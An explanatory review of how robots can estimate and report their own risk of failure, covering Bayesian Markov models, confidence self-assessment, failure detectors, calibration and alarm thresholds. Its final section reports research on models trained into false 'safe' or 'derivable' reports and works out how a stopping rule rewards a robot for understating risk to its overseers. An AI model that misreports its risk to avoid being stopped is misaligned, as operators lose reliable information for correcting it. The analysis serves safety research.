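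To show how the figures change as data arrive, the researchers made the 50th mission a long one, with 522 transitions. Over the first 100 steps, the ranges for the probabilities of completion and catastrophe widened, partly because the robot had not found the valves at speed 1 as often as expected. It found them at that speed on step 101, and the ranges narrowed. The completion probability also jumped whenever the robot reached the valves, as it should, because the robot was then closer to finishing.

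These results show that the estimation method works when the model is right. The simulator and the robot's model had the same states, so the experiment couldn't test whether six states, or even sixty, are enough to describe a real seabed.

The estimate for x was 3.2 in 100,000, safely above the true value of 1 in 100,000. However, the experts in this example are wrongly 90 per cent confident that x is zero, and the bound keeps falling as the failure-free record grows. It reaches the true value at about 4,100 transitions, or around 160 missions at the rate of the first 49. After that, the "conservative" estimate would be too low. A robot with this true risk has a 96 per cent chance of making 4,100 transitions without a catastrophe, so the mistake would probably not show up in its record.

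The method is therefore conservative about everything except θ. Zhao and colleagues mention an alternative that does not require the experts to claim perfection. The experts could, for example, say they are 90 per cent confident that x is below 0.001, and support this with evidence that the developers followed a strict safety standard.

### Mud that the sensor misses

The simulated robot's 50th mission took place in the same conditions as the first 49. Suppose it had instead entered a much larger patch of mud. From experience, the robot expects to leave mud with a probability of 0.27 to 0.33 at each step. If it leaves only 5 times in 50 steps, rather than about 15, the data conflict with the prior. With a prior worth between 100 and 300 observations, the new range is 0.21 to 0.30, which is wider than the old one. The forecasts for the whole mission become less certain as well. Zhao and colleagues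 count this as an advantage over related methods, whose ranges always narrow as data arrive, even if the data contradict the prior. (Their own example is that a large body of muddy water raises the probability of leaving from 0.3 to 0.8. This appears to be a slip, because a larger patch should be harder to leave.)

The warning may weaken as the robot gains experience. The simulated robot's estimate of x implies that it had recorded about 1,280 transitions in muddy water by its 50th mission. If all of these counted in full, the same 50 surprising steps would produce a range of 0.264 to 0.323, slightly narrower than before. To keep the warning sensitive, engineers would have to limit the weight of old data.

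It is more dangerous if the sensor fails to detect the mud at all. The software then still places the robot in the normal search state, so the robot continues at speed 1 or speed 2 instead of switching to the safe speed for low visibility. Its risk forecast also starts from the wrong state, so it is wrong even if every probability in the model is correct.

The only clue is that the robot's log shows one uneventful search step after another. Zhao and colleagues assume that a robot moving this fast in mud will never find the valves, and because the sensor has failed, the robot never records entering mud. In normal conditions, the probability of an uneventful step is 1 − 0.045 − 0.175 = 0.78. Ten in a row would happen about 8 per cent of the time, and 20 in a row only 0.7 per cent. The observations therefore begin to conflict with all four expected probabilities, which are for finding the valves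 and for entering mud at each of the two speeds.

This warning is slow and ambiguous. The robot may have taken 20 steps at an unsafe speed before the pattern is clear, and a robot searching in the wrong place, in unusually clear water, would produce the same log. Meanwhile, the estimated chance of running into mud falls, because the robot is in mud but records no encounters with it. Software that only compares the risk estimate with a limit could miss the warning, which is the conflict between the data and the prior. Zhao and colleagues do not specify how large that conflict should be before the robot stops, and they describe this case without simulating it.

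If the sensor had also missed the mud on earlier missions, there might be no warning, because the robot would have learned from those missions that long uneventful searches are normal.

### Six mooring chains

The group's later work lets the robot use its forecasts to decide what to do next. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) simulated an underwater robot inspecting six chains that moor floating wind turbines to the seabed. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can try to clean it with a water jet. If the attempt fails, the robot can try again or move on to the next chain. In very rare cases, an attempt may cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot.

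The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which uses rates instead of probabilities per step. If the events that would take the robot out of a state have a combined rate r, the probability that it leaves within time t is 1 − e^(−rt). This lets the model take account of how long each task lasts. The robot estimates ranges for the uncertain rates and uses them to check possible plans against three requirements:

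- The probability of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5 per cent.
- The expected energy use must not exceed the energy left.
- Among the plans that meet both limits, the robot must choose one that cleans the most chains.

A plan specifies which of the remaining chains the robot will clean. At chain 3, there were eight plans that included cleaning that chain, because the robot could either clean or skip each of the three chains after it. The robot rechecked these plans before each attempt:

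| Attempt at chain 3 | Plans within both limits | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All eight | Plan 1, which cleaned the most chains | Failed |
| Second | Seven (2 to 8) | Plan 3, picked at random from three equally good plans | Failed |
| Third | Five (4 to 8) | Plan 5, which cleaned the most chains | Succeeded |

The plans that dropped out exceeded the energy limit because each failed attempt had used energy. The damage limit had no effect in this run, but it did in another, which Zhao and colleagues describe in a supplement to the study. In that run, a robot repeatedly fails to clean the same chain, and the range for its probability of avoiding catastrophe widens with each failure. The whole range is above 95 per cent before each of the first three attempts, but part of it is below that before the fourth, so no plan is acceptable any longer and the robot skips the chain.

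The robot stopped trying to clean the chain because it could no longer show that the risk was acceptable, even though nothing had been damaged. A self-certifying robot ought to behave this way, but somebody then has to send another robot or a human crew to do the cleaning.

The 5 per cent limit is very loose. A robot that ran this risk on every mission would be more likely than not to have a catastrophe within 14 missions. The limit is also more than 30 times the highest catastrophe risk forecast for the valve-turning robot. The simulation shows that a robot can apply a limit, but a real robot's limit would have to come from its certificate.

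Zhao and colleagues also timed the checks over ten runs. They counted 64 plans at the first chain, including those that skip it, and the number halves at each later chain. Model checking took nearly all the time, while estimating the rates and choosing a plan took very little. They considered the delay reasonable for this mission. But each chain added to the farm doubles the number of plans, so a farm with 20 chains would have more than a million at the start, and the robot would need a method that does not check every plan.

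The later method cannot account for the undetected mud, because it assumes that the robot's true state is observable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models for robots with unreliable sensors in which the state is only partially observable. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with hidden Markov models, which infer the state from indirect signs. Such a model could, for example, include a 20 per cent chance that the robot is in mud even when the sensor shows clear water. As far as Zhao and colleagues knew, however, tools for verifying hidden Markov models existed only for versions that move in discrete steps, so they would not work with the continuous-time model of the mooring chains.

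### From simulation to real robots

Both of the group's studies used simulated missions. The later one used MOOS-IvP, a widely used software platform that runs on real underwater vehicles, which should make a sea trial easier. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a real-world trial with an underwater vehicle, but it concerned policies for planning missions, not a robot's reports about its own safety. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated a real inspection robot, but it compared readings with thresholds and did not calculate the probability of failure. Their 2021 review of robots for offshore wind farms found none that could certify its own state of health during a mission.

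A useful trial would test the robot's calibration over many missions. Engineers could collect enough data to check forecasts of completion within a reasonable time. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check, because a robot that forecast a risk of 1 in 1,000 per mission when the true risk was 1 in 100 would still probably complete 50 missions without a catastrophe.

### If the model or the prior is wrong

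Like a monitor, the calculation leaves out any hazard that nobody listed. Suppose that on 1 per cent of missions the valve-turning robot gets caught in an abandoned fishing net and is lost. If no state in the model represents the net, the forecast of catastrophe remains between 0.08 and 0.155 per cent, although the true risk is more than six times the top of that range. The range would not widen either, because it reflects only uncertainty about the transitions in the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that an inadequate safety analysis could lead to an unsound model.

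Adding more states solves only part of the problem, because each new state brings more unknown probabilities, which need more expert judgement and sensor data. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a similar difficulty. The model, generated automatically from an engineering description of the robot, was larger than expected. Its designers had to find a level of detail that captured the relevant behaviour but still allowed a computer to check the model.

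A model can also be wrong about how the robot moves between states, even if it includes all the right ones. If silt gradually damages the propeller, the risk grows with every minute in the mud, which contradicts the assumption that the risk depends only on the present state. Engineers could split the muddy state into "propeller clean" and "propeller clogged", but the robot would then need a way to tell them apart.

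A wrong prior has a less lasting effect when the event is common, because the data eventually correct it. Suppose experts expect one failed cleaning attempt an hour, and the true rate is three. If they give this prior the same weight as 10 hours of observation, the robot's estimate after 100 hours will be about 2.8. If they give it the weight of 2,000 hours, the estimate will still be only 1.1. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the mooring-chain study, tested priors that were too high and too low and found that the more trust experts place in a prior, the more observations the robot may need to overcome it. If the true rate changes during the mission, the robot needs a separate method to detect the change and reset its estimates.

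For catastrophic damage, there are no failures to correct the prior. In the mooring-chain study, experts divide their confidence between bands of possible damage rates instead of stating how sure they are that the rate is zero. The simulated robot's prior gave about 88 per cent confidence to a damage rate below roughly 1 in 100 million per unit of time, 10 per cent to a rate between that and roughly 1 in 10 million, and 2 per cent to anything higher. With such a prior, the upper limit on the estimate never falls much below 1 in 100 million, however long the robot works without damage. This avoids the steady fall towards zero in the 2018 method.

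But early in a mission, the upper limit depends almost entirely on the 2 per cent that the experts left for higher rates. After 1,000 units of time without damage, the formula gives an upper limit of about 8.4 in a million, which is more than 800 times the rate that the experts were 88 per cent confident of staying below. If they had left 1 per cent instead, the limit would be about half as high. Few experts could say whether 1 or 2 per cent was the better figure, yet the choice could determine whether a plan meets the damage limit.

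Zhao and colleagues write that the true rates lie within the estimated intervals, but they prove only that the interval covers every average estimate consistent with the experts' stated confidence. The true rate can be higher than the interval's upper limit. If it were 100 in a million, the robot would still have a 90 per cent chance of working for 1,000 units of time without damage, and the upper limit would then be about 12 times too low.

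## Training a robot to predict its own failures

The valve-turning robot's forecasts depended on a six-state Markov chain that engineers drew up by hand. A robot that drives across rubble or tidies a kitchen meets too many situations for engineers to model this way. If such a robot already plans with a model of the world, it can simulate its plan many times and count how often the result is good enough. Otherwise, engineers can train a predictor on records of earlier successes and failures.

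### Confidence from the robot's planning model

Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise a method of the simulating kind, which they call factorized machine self-confidence. It divides a robot's confidence in a task into five factors:

- outcome assessment, which is how well the plan is likely to turn out
- solver quality, which is how good the plan is compared with what the best planning software would produce
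- model quality, which is how well the robot's model fits the task
- alignment, which is whether the robot is pursuing what the user wants
- past experience with similar tasks

Israelsen and Ahmed had worked out how to compute only the first two, assuming the other three were ideal. Three years later, in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) still discussed those three as unsolved problems. This gap is serious because a robot with a wrong model of the seabed will use that model in all 100 simulations and may be very confident about the result.

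Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used outcome assessment for a simulated robot that crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 at the goal and loses 100 if it falls into a crater, which ends the task. Before the robot sets off, its software goes through these steps:

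1. It simulates the trip 100 times and records the total points for each trip.
2. It compares the totals with a required result, which the researchers set at zero.
3. It divides the average gain above the required result by the average shortfall below it.
4. It converts the ratio to a scale from −1 to +1, on which 0 means that gains and shortfalls balance.
5. It translates the number into one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good".

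Suppose 90 of 100 simulated trips reach the goal with 70 points each, and 10 end in a crater with −115 points each. The gains average 0.9 × 70 = 63 points per trip, and the shortfalls average 0.1 × 115 = 11.5. The ratio of gains to shortfalls is about 5.5, so the score is well above zero.

This score depends on the size of gains and losses as well as how often they occur, so it is not a probability of success. With the same points, a robot that fell into a crater on 30 per cent of its trips would still score above zero, so an operator would be wrong to take a positive score to mean that the trip was safe.

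Solver quality addresses a different weakness: a robot's onboard computer may have time to find only a rough plan. Engineers run a slow, trusted planner on many example tasks and train a model to predict how well the planner would do on a new one. The robot then compares its own plan with that prediction.

### What the statements did for operators

Israelsen and Ahmed report a study in which 255 people each made 40 decisions about whether to dispatch a simulated delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. Those who saw one or both of the computed factors earned clearly higher total scores. Seeing the factors also increased their trust in the truck, though this effect was smaller, and made almost no difference to how long they took to decide.

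Conlon and colleagues gave their 155 online participants more control. Each could let the robot drive, take over at a small cost in bonus pay, or abort the task. The robot's reports came from the calculation above for some participants and were random for others. Everyone also completed tasks without reports. Some participants also had a robot that followed its policy, while others had one that made random moves about half the time.

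Participants failed significantly less often with computed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1), but their test statistic and sample size imply a value of about 0.15, which is rather small. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the improvement may have come from giving up on tasks that would otherwise have failed. Giving up would still be useful if failure meant losing a real robot.

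The comparison doesn't show how much the accuracy of the reports mattered. Any warning might make people more careful, and Conlon and colleagues did not test whether computed reports prevented more failures than random ones.

The robot's reports had little effect on trust. Participants rated its capability and reliability slightly higher when it gave computed reports, but neither increase was statistically significant. How well the robot drove made a much larger difference, about one standard deviation.

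People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, which is the most worrying result for self-certification. They drove more themselves when the robot reported low confidence and handed over control when it reported high confidence. A false report of "very good" would encourage an operator to stop intervening just when the robot needed help. Even the computed reports may have been false for some robots. Conlon and colleagues describe the simulations behind these reports as using the robot's normal policy, so the reports would have overrated a robot that ignored that policy half the time.

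### Reassessing during the task

An assessment made before departure can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) describe an algorithm called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), which updates the assessment when necessary. Instead of points, ET-GOA uses outcomes that an operator can name, such as the number of craters hit or packages delivered. The robot reports its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will do better than a chosen target.

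The simulations before departure also provide a prediction for each step of the task, such as how many craters the robot will have in view. During the task, the software compares each observation with its prediction by calculating a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the prediction for one step is as follows:

| Craters in view | Predicted probability | Surprise index if observed |
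|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2% | 0 |

A low index means the observation was surprising. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so the robot would carry on if it saw one crater. If it saw two, it would simulate the rest of the task again from its current position and report its new confidence. Even if its predictions were perfect, this robot would see two or three craters at one in ten such steps, but an unnecessary reassessment uses only computing time.

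The researchers tested ET-GOA on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals. Craters damaged the robot, and dust disturbed its sensors and movement. When the robot's map was correct, assessing the three goals once at the start worked as well as ET-GOA, and both beat choosing a goal at random. In another test, the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map. In 100 attempts with each method, ET-GOA made significantly more deliveries than either alternative. In a separate experiment, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

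These tests suited the algorithm because the researchers changed only the craters and dust, which the robot was monitoring, and the robot's model of its own movement matched the simulator. A damaged wheel would be harder to deal with. If the software monitored the robot's position, it would notice that the robot was not where it should be, but it would then simulate the rest of the task as if the wheel still worked. The new confidence could be as high as the old one, in which case the algorithm's repeated triggering would be a better warning than the confidence it reported. Conlon and colleagues planned to test the algorithm next on real robots and with human operators.

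### Learning blind spots from people

A trained predictor needs labelled examples but not a planning model. Each label may cover a whole run ("the robot dropped the cup"), a moment ("the grip slipped here") or a type of place ("the robot cannot find people in this room").

The hardest examples to label are a robot's blind spots, situations where it acts confidently but wrongly because it cannot tell them apart from safe ones. A person has to identify them because they cannot be found from the robot's own data. One way is to have the person demonstrate the task while software marks each moment when the robot would have acted differently. Another is to let the robot work under supervision and mark each moment when the supervisor corrects it.

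A correction is usually better evidence of danger than a difference from a demonstration. If the demonstrator approaches a valve from the left and the robot would have come from the right, both routes may be safe. But corrections are riskier to collect, because the robot has to get close to making a mistake, and a supervisor who looks away for a moment will in effect label a dangerous action as safe.

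Labels for blind spots often seem to contradict each other. Suppose the valve-turning robot cannot sense water currents. Still water and a strong current look the same in its data, but the supervisor stops it only when the current is strong. If the current is strong in 30 per cent of these cases, the same recorded situation will be labelled safe 70 per cent of the time and unsafe 30 per cent. The predictor should learn that the risk is 30 per cent, rather than adopt the majority label of "safe", and engineers should consider giving the robot a current meter.

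### Recognising unfamiliar surroundings

A predictor can learn only about situations similar to those in its examples, so it is useful for a robot to recognise when it is somewhere new. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, describe a simple way to do this. A small neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software measures the distance d between the new list and the nearest one in memory. The probability that the surroundings are known is then:

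P(known) = exp(−d² / S²)

Burghouts and colleagues chose S using a large collection of photographs of places, so that the typical distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour gives a probability of 0.5. Half that distance gives about 0.84, and twice that distance gives about 0.06.

If the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in that place and stores the answer. If the probability is high enough, the robot uses the answer stored for the most similar image. The researchers tested this on images recorded by a robot in an office building, where the task was to find people. The person confirmed that the robot was competent in a corridor, where people stood in plain view, and the software applied that answer to other corridors. In a laboratory, desks and chairs hid people from the camera, so the person said that the robot was not competent there. On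 a second trip along the same route, the software did not need to ask.

Burghouts and colleagues also describe a version that starts with general statements, such as "not competent in nature". It combines visual similarity with similarity between words, so a park counts as somewhat like nature because it looks like a forest. This lets an engineer flag a type of place as a problem before the robot has been there.

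The demonstration shows how the method works, but Burghouts and colleagues give no error rates, and a second trip along the same route is an easy test. The method also assumes that the robot will perform equally well in places that look alike, which may be wrong even in a familiar corridor if someone is lying on the floor. Another weakness is that the method's "probability" comes from distances between photographs, not from any record of how often the robot failed.

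### Failure detectors for learned policies

Recent work on failure prediction focuses on vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup to the upright position", into arm movements. They need a failure detector because they often fail at tasks outside their training. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

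*SAFE* describes a detector that converts the numbers inside a robot's control network into a failure score at each step. The researchers trained it on runs labelled only as successes or failures. They hoped failures in different tasks would produce similar internal patterns, so that the detector would also work on tasks outside its training data.

The researchers tested the detector on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a lid on a pot. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task and kept three tasks out of the training data. The detector should give failed runs higher scores than successful ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one failed and one successful run, the better version did this about 87 per cent of the time on familiar tasks but only 64 per cent on unseen ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The 87 per cent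 figure is slightly inflated because the researchers also used those familiar runs to choose the detector's settings. In simulation, the gap between familiar and unseen tasks was much smaller, with averages of 81 and 78 per cent.

A detector can easily seem to work when it doesn't. In one of the simulators, successful runs stopped as soon as the robot finished, while failed runs continued until time ran out, so a detector that just measured elapsed time would have had a perfect score. To prevent this, the researchers cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing the scores.

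In one simulated test, the detector predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. That is useful if it leads an operator to cancel the task. But the robot had barely moved, so the detector must have been responding to the scene or the instruction rather than to a mistake. A robot also needs the separate ability to notice problems as they happen, such as a slipping grip.

### Calibration

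A detector's score may rank runs well without being a usable probability. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the standard definition of a calibrated robot. If C is the robot's stated confidence and Y is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for every level of confidence c:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

In other words, a robot that reports 80 per cent confidence should succeed in 80 per cent of the runs where it does so. Suppose a robot makes 200 runs with these results:

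| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This robot is calibrated when it reports 80 per cent confidence, too cautious at 60 and overconfident at 95. The overconfidence is the more dangerous error, because an operator is least likely to watch the robot when it reports 95 per cent. At that level it fails in 15 per cent of runs, three times the 5 per cent it predicts.

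Engineers can correct such errors by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes a version of this called action-wise Platt scaling. The correction relies on past results, so it may be wrong when the task changes. It also assumes that the robot reports the confidence it calculated, which is a separate problem.

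A robot's reports can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which runs to stop. The robot in the table succeeded in 160 of its 200 runs, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had reported an 80 per cent chance of success every time.

### Setting an alarm threshold

An operator usually needs an alarm as well as a score, so someone has to decide how high the score must be to raise one. A common method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the scores of past successful runs. In its simplest form, engineers take the highest score that each of n successful runs reached and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a fraction α, they use the peak in position k:

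k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and a 5 per cent target, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being in the top five and so exceeding the threshold.

The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but a 5 per cent target requires at least 19 successful runs. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no past peak can serve as the threshold.

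The 5 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. The true false-alarm rate for the set they have may be higher or lower. The rate is between about 2 and 9 per cent for nine in ten such sets, and above 5 per cent for about 44 per cent of them. A certifier who requires a firm limit should therefore ask for a safety margin.

Many detectors for learned policies use some form of this method. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) both vary the threshold during the run, because scores may rise and fall even when the run is going well. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), tested on six real-world tasks, raises an alarm if either of two detectors exceeds its threshold. This can catch failures that one detector would miss, but it can also increase false alarms. If each detector had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the combined rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

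The calculation fails if new runs don't resemble the old ones. Suppose engineers set the valve-turning robot's threshold in still water. In a current, the arm shakes and all its scores go up, so the robot may raise alarms on half of its successful runs. In murky water, the scores might go down, and the robot would raise fewer alarms even though its work was harder. *SAFE* reports this kind of problem with unseen tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the limit in two of its five test settings but was higher in the other three.

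The threshold also does not limit missed failures, even when the new runs resemble the old ones, because it is calculated without any failed runs. A detector that gave each run a random score would keep to its 5 per cent false-alarm limit but miss 95 per cent of failures.

### Limiting misses

To limit misses, engineers need recorded failures, to which they could apply the same reasoning in reverse. With 99 failed runs, they would take the highest score each run reached before failing and set the threshold at the fifth smallest of these scores. A new failure that resembled the old ones would have a 5 per cent chance of staying below the threshold and being missed.

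This threshold may conflict with the one for false alarms. If the successful runs require a threshold of at least 0.8 and the failed runs require one of at most 0.6, no threshold meets both targets. The engineers then need to improve the detector or accept weaker targets. If they set the threshold using only successful runs, they would not see the conflict.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set both limits together in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector also reads a vision-language-action model's internal numbers, but its training labels include the time of each failure. Another AI model, Gemini, found these times from videos of the runs, at a cost of about one cent per failed run. The researchers trained the detector only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn what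 leads to a failure, such as a dropped cup, rather than what the failure looks like. In their main simulated tests, other ways of labelling the failed runs reduced early detection by 24 to 50 per cent on average.

They chose the threshold using a method called Learn-then-Test. It tries many thresholds on recorded successes and failures and keeps only those with enough evidence that they meet both limits. There is at least a 90 per cent chance that every threshold it keeps meets both limits on runs that resemble the recorded ones. If no threshold qualifies, it returns none.

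They repeated the experiment 14 times in simulation, dividing the data differently each time and using 92 to 120 recorded failures to set the threshold. The table shows average percentages for three ways of setting the same detector's threshold, with a false-alarm target of 20 per cent. Learn-then-Test also had to guarantee that the detector would catch at least 35 per cent of failures by the time they happened.

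| Method | Repetitions with a threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught in time, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed threshold | 14 of 14 | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Conformal, varying threshold | 14 of 14 | 18% | 54% | 31% | 47% |
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |

On familiar tasks, both conformal methods met the 20 per cent target on average. But the fixed threshold met it in only 57 per cent of the repetitions, which is unsurprising because the method limits only the average. On unseen tasks, each conformal method met the target in 21 per cent of the repetitions. Learn-then-Test met it in 71 per cent of the repetitions where it gave a threshold.

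This does not make Learn-then-Test the better detector, because it used the same scores with a stricter threshold and so also caught fewer failures than the fixed threshold did. Its averages leave out the seven repetitions in which it gave no threshold, and those may have been the harder ones. Its advantage is that it shows engineers before deployment when their evidence cannot support the limits they want. When Podolinsky and colleagues set a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent, it could guarantee in fewer than half of the repetitions that the detector would catch 10 per cent of failures in time.

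The guarantee is also weak, because catching at least 35 per cent of failures still allows the robot to miss up to 65 per cent. A stronger guarantee would need a better detector, more recorded failures or both. On unseen tasks there is no guarantee, and in three of the seven repetitions with a threshold, the detector caught less than 35 per cent of failures.

### A real arm, and how to read an alarm

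Podolinsky and colleagues also tested the detector on a Kinova arm with eight tabletop tasks, such as putting a mushroom on a plate. The arm failed in 254 of 399 runs. The researchers measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. The detector scored about 48 per cent on familiar tasks and 26 per cent on a task left out of its training. Raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20 per cent, so the detector did only slightly better than chance on unseen tasks.

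The researchers could not use Learn-then-Test on the real arm because they had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting each threshold. They did show that an alarm could be useful. In one run, the detector predicted that the gripper would miss the mushroom, so the software paused the arm and moved it towards the mushroom, which the arm then picked up. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

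Even on familiar tasks, the meaning of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of runs that fail, β the share of failures that raise an alarm and α the share of successes that do, then:

P(failure | alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

More than half of the runs in these experiments ended in failure, so most alarms were correct. A robot good enough to work in a nuclear plant would fail far less often. Suppose it failed in 1 per cent of 10,000 runs and its detector did as well as Learn-then-Test did on familiar tasks in the table. The detector would catch 58 of the 100 failures in time and miss the other 42 or catch them too late. It would also raise about 1,030 false alarms, so roughly 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

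## Training a robot to report its predictions truthfully

A robot that predicts its failures well may still misreport them, because training can change its reports without changing its predictions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced this effect in small language models in *Honesty Is a Race*. The models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules, and training rewarded the answer "derivable" whether or not it was correct. In some training runs, the models ended up giving that answer to at least four in five of the puzzles where it was wrong.

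Before training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, the probe still scored a derivable puzzle above an underivable one in 92 to 99 per cent of random pairs. The activations therefore still differed between the two kinds of puzzle, although the models' answers no longer reflected the difference. The scores had shifted, however, so the probe's old cutoff now misclassified most underivable puzzles as derivable.

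Failure detectors improve predictions of whether a robot will fail. *CalVLA* (2026) also improves prediction, by training a robot policy on the outcomes of its attempts so that the probabilities it assigns to its actions better indicate whether it will succeed. Neither method helps if training rewards the robot more for falsely reporting that it is safe than for truthfully reporting danger.

### What a false report is worth

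Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing its mission and 0 for stopping, and loses c if it has an accident. If it reports danger, it must stop. With an accident probability of p, the expected reward for reporting "safe" and carrying on is:

(1 − p) − pc = 1 − p(1 + c)

Reporting "safe" earns more on average than stopping, which earns 0, whenever the risk p is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 10, this threshold is 9.1 per cent. If the robot's certificate sets a limit of 5 per cent, the robot gains from a false report whenever the true risk is between 5 and 9.1 per cent. Training can produce these false reports without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whichever reports earn more. For the threshold to match a limit of 1 in 1,000, c must be 999.

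A robot can learn only from accidents that happen in training, so raising c, the obvious remedy, does nothing if none happen. A robot with a true risk of 2 accidents in 1,000 missions, twice that limit, has a 37 per cent chance of completing 500 training missions without one. If it does, training will have rewarded every "safe" report it made.

A large penalty can also teach a robot to give up. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the same calculation on school mathematics problems. Their model scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a fixed number of points for a wrong answer. It was 70 per cent accurate at first, so answering would raise its score on average if the penalty was below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3 it kept answering, but with a penalty of about 9 it eventually answered at most 3 per cent of the problems. Even then, it would have gained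 by answering any problem it had more than a 90 per cent chance of solving, and there were probably many such problems. The penalty seems to have taught it to stop answering rather than to recognise the hard problems.

### Scoring the forecast

If the robot reports a probability instead of "safe" or "danger", its trainers can score the number. The Brier score is the squared error (a − q)², where q is the reported probability of an accident and a is 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

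p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If the true risk is 10 per cent, a truthful report has an expected score of 0.09. Reporting 5 per cent raises it to 0.0925, and reporting 20 per cent raises it to 0.1.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this score to train a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p, and reports p, has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

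Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalties, so a truthful answer at 30 per cent confidence would earn about −0.31. The model would earn 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.03 for the model trained with a proper score and 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62 and 63 per cent respectively. On other kinds of questions the gaps were larger, at 0.21 and 0.46. This is good evidence that a proper score can train a model to report its confidence truthfully when nothing else depends on the report, as in these experiments, where nobody used low confidence as a reason to stop the model.

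### How a stopping rule undoes the score

Suppose a robot must stop if it reports a risk above 5 per cent, and its true risk is 10 per cent. Reporting 5 per cent adds 0.0025 to its expected penalty and lets it carry on. If the reward for carrying on is larger than that, the robot does better by making the false report. With c = 5, carrying on is worth 0.4, which is 160 times the added penalty.

Trainers could multiply the squared error by a large weight, but no weight is large enough for every risk above the limit. At a true risk of 6 per cent, the lie increases the unweighted penalty by 0.0001 and carrying on is worth 0.64, so the weight would have to exceed 6,400. The required weight grows as the true risk approaches the limit, because the lie becomes smaller. A large weight would still confine false reports to risks just above the limit, and engineers could allow for that by setting the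 robot's limit slightly below the certified one.

Heavy weights bring another problem. In reviewing earlier research, *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions that a forecaster may take undesirable actions to make its forecasts more accurate. With a weight of 6,400, even a truthful forecast of 5 per cent carries an average penalty of 304. The robot would score far higher by sitting still in clear water and correctly forecasting no risk.

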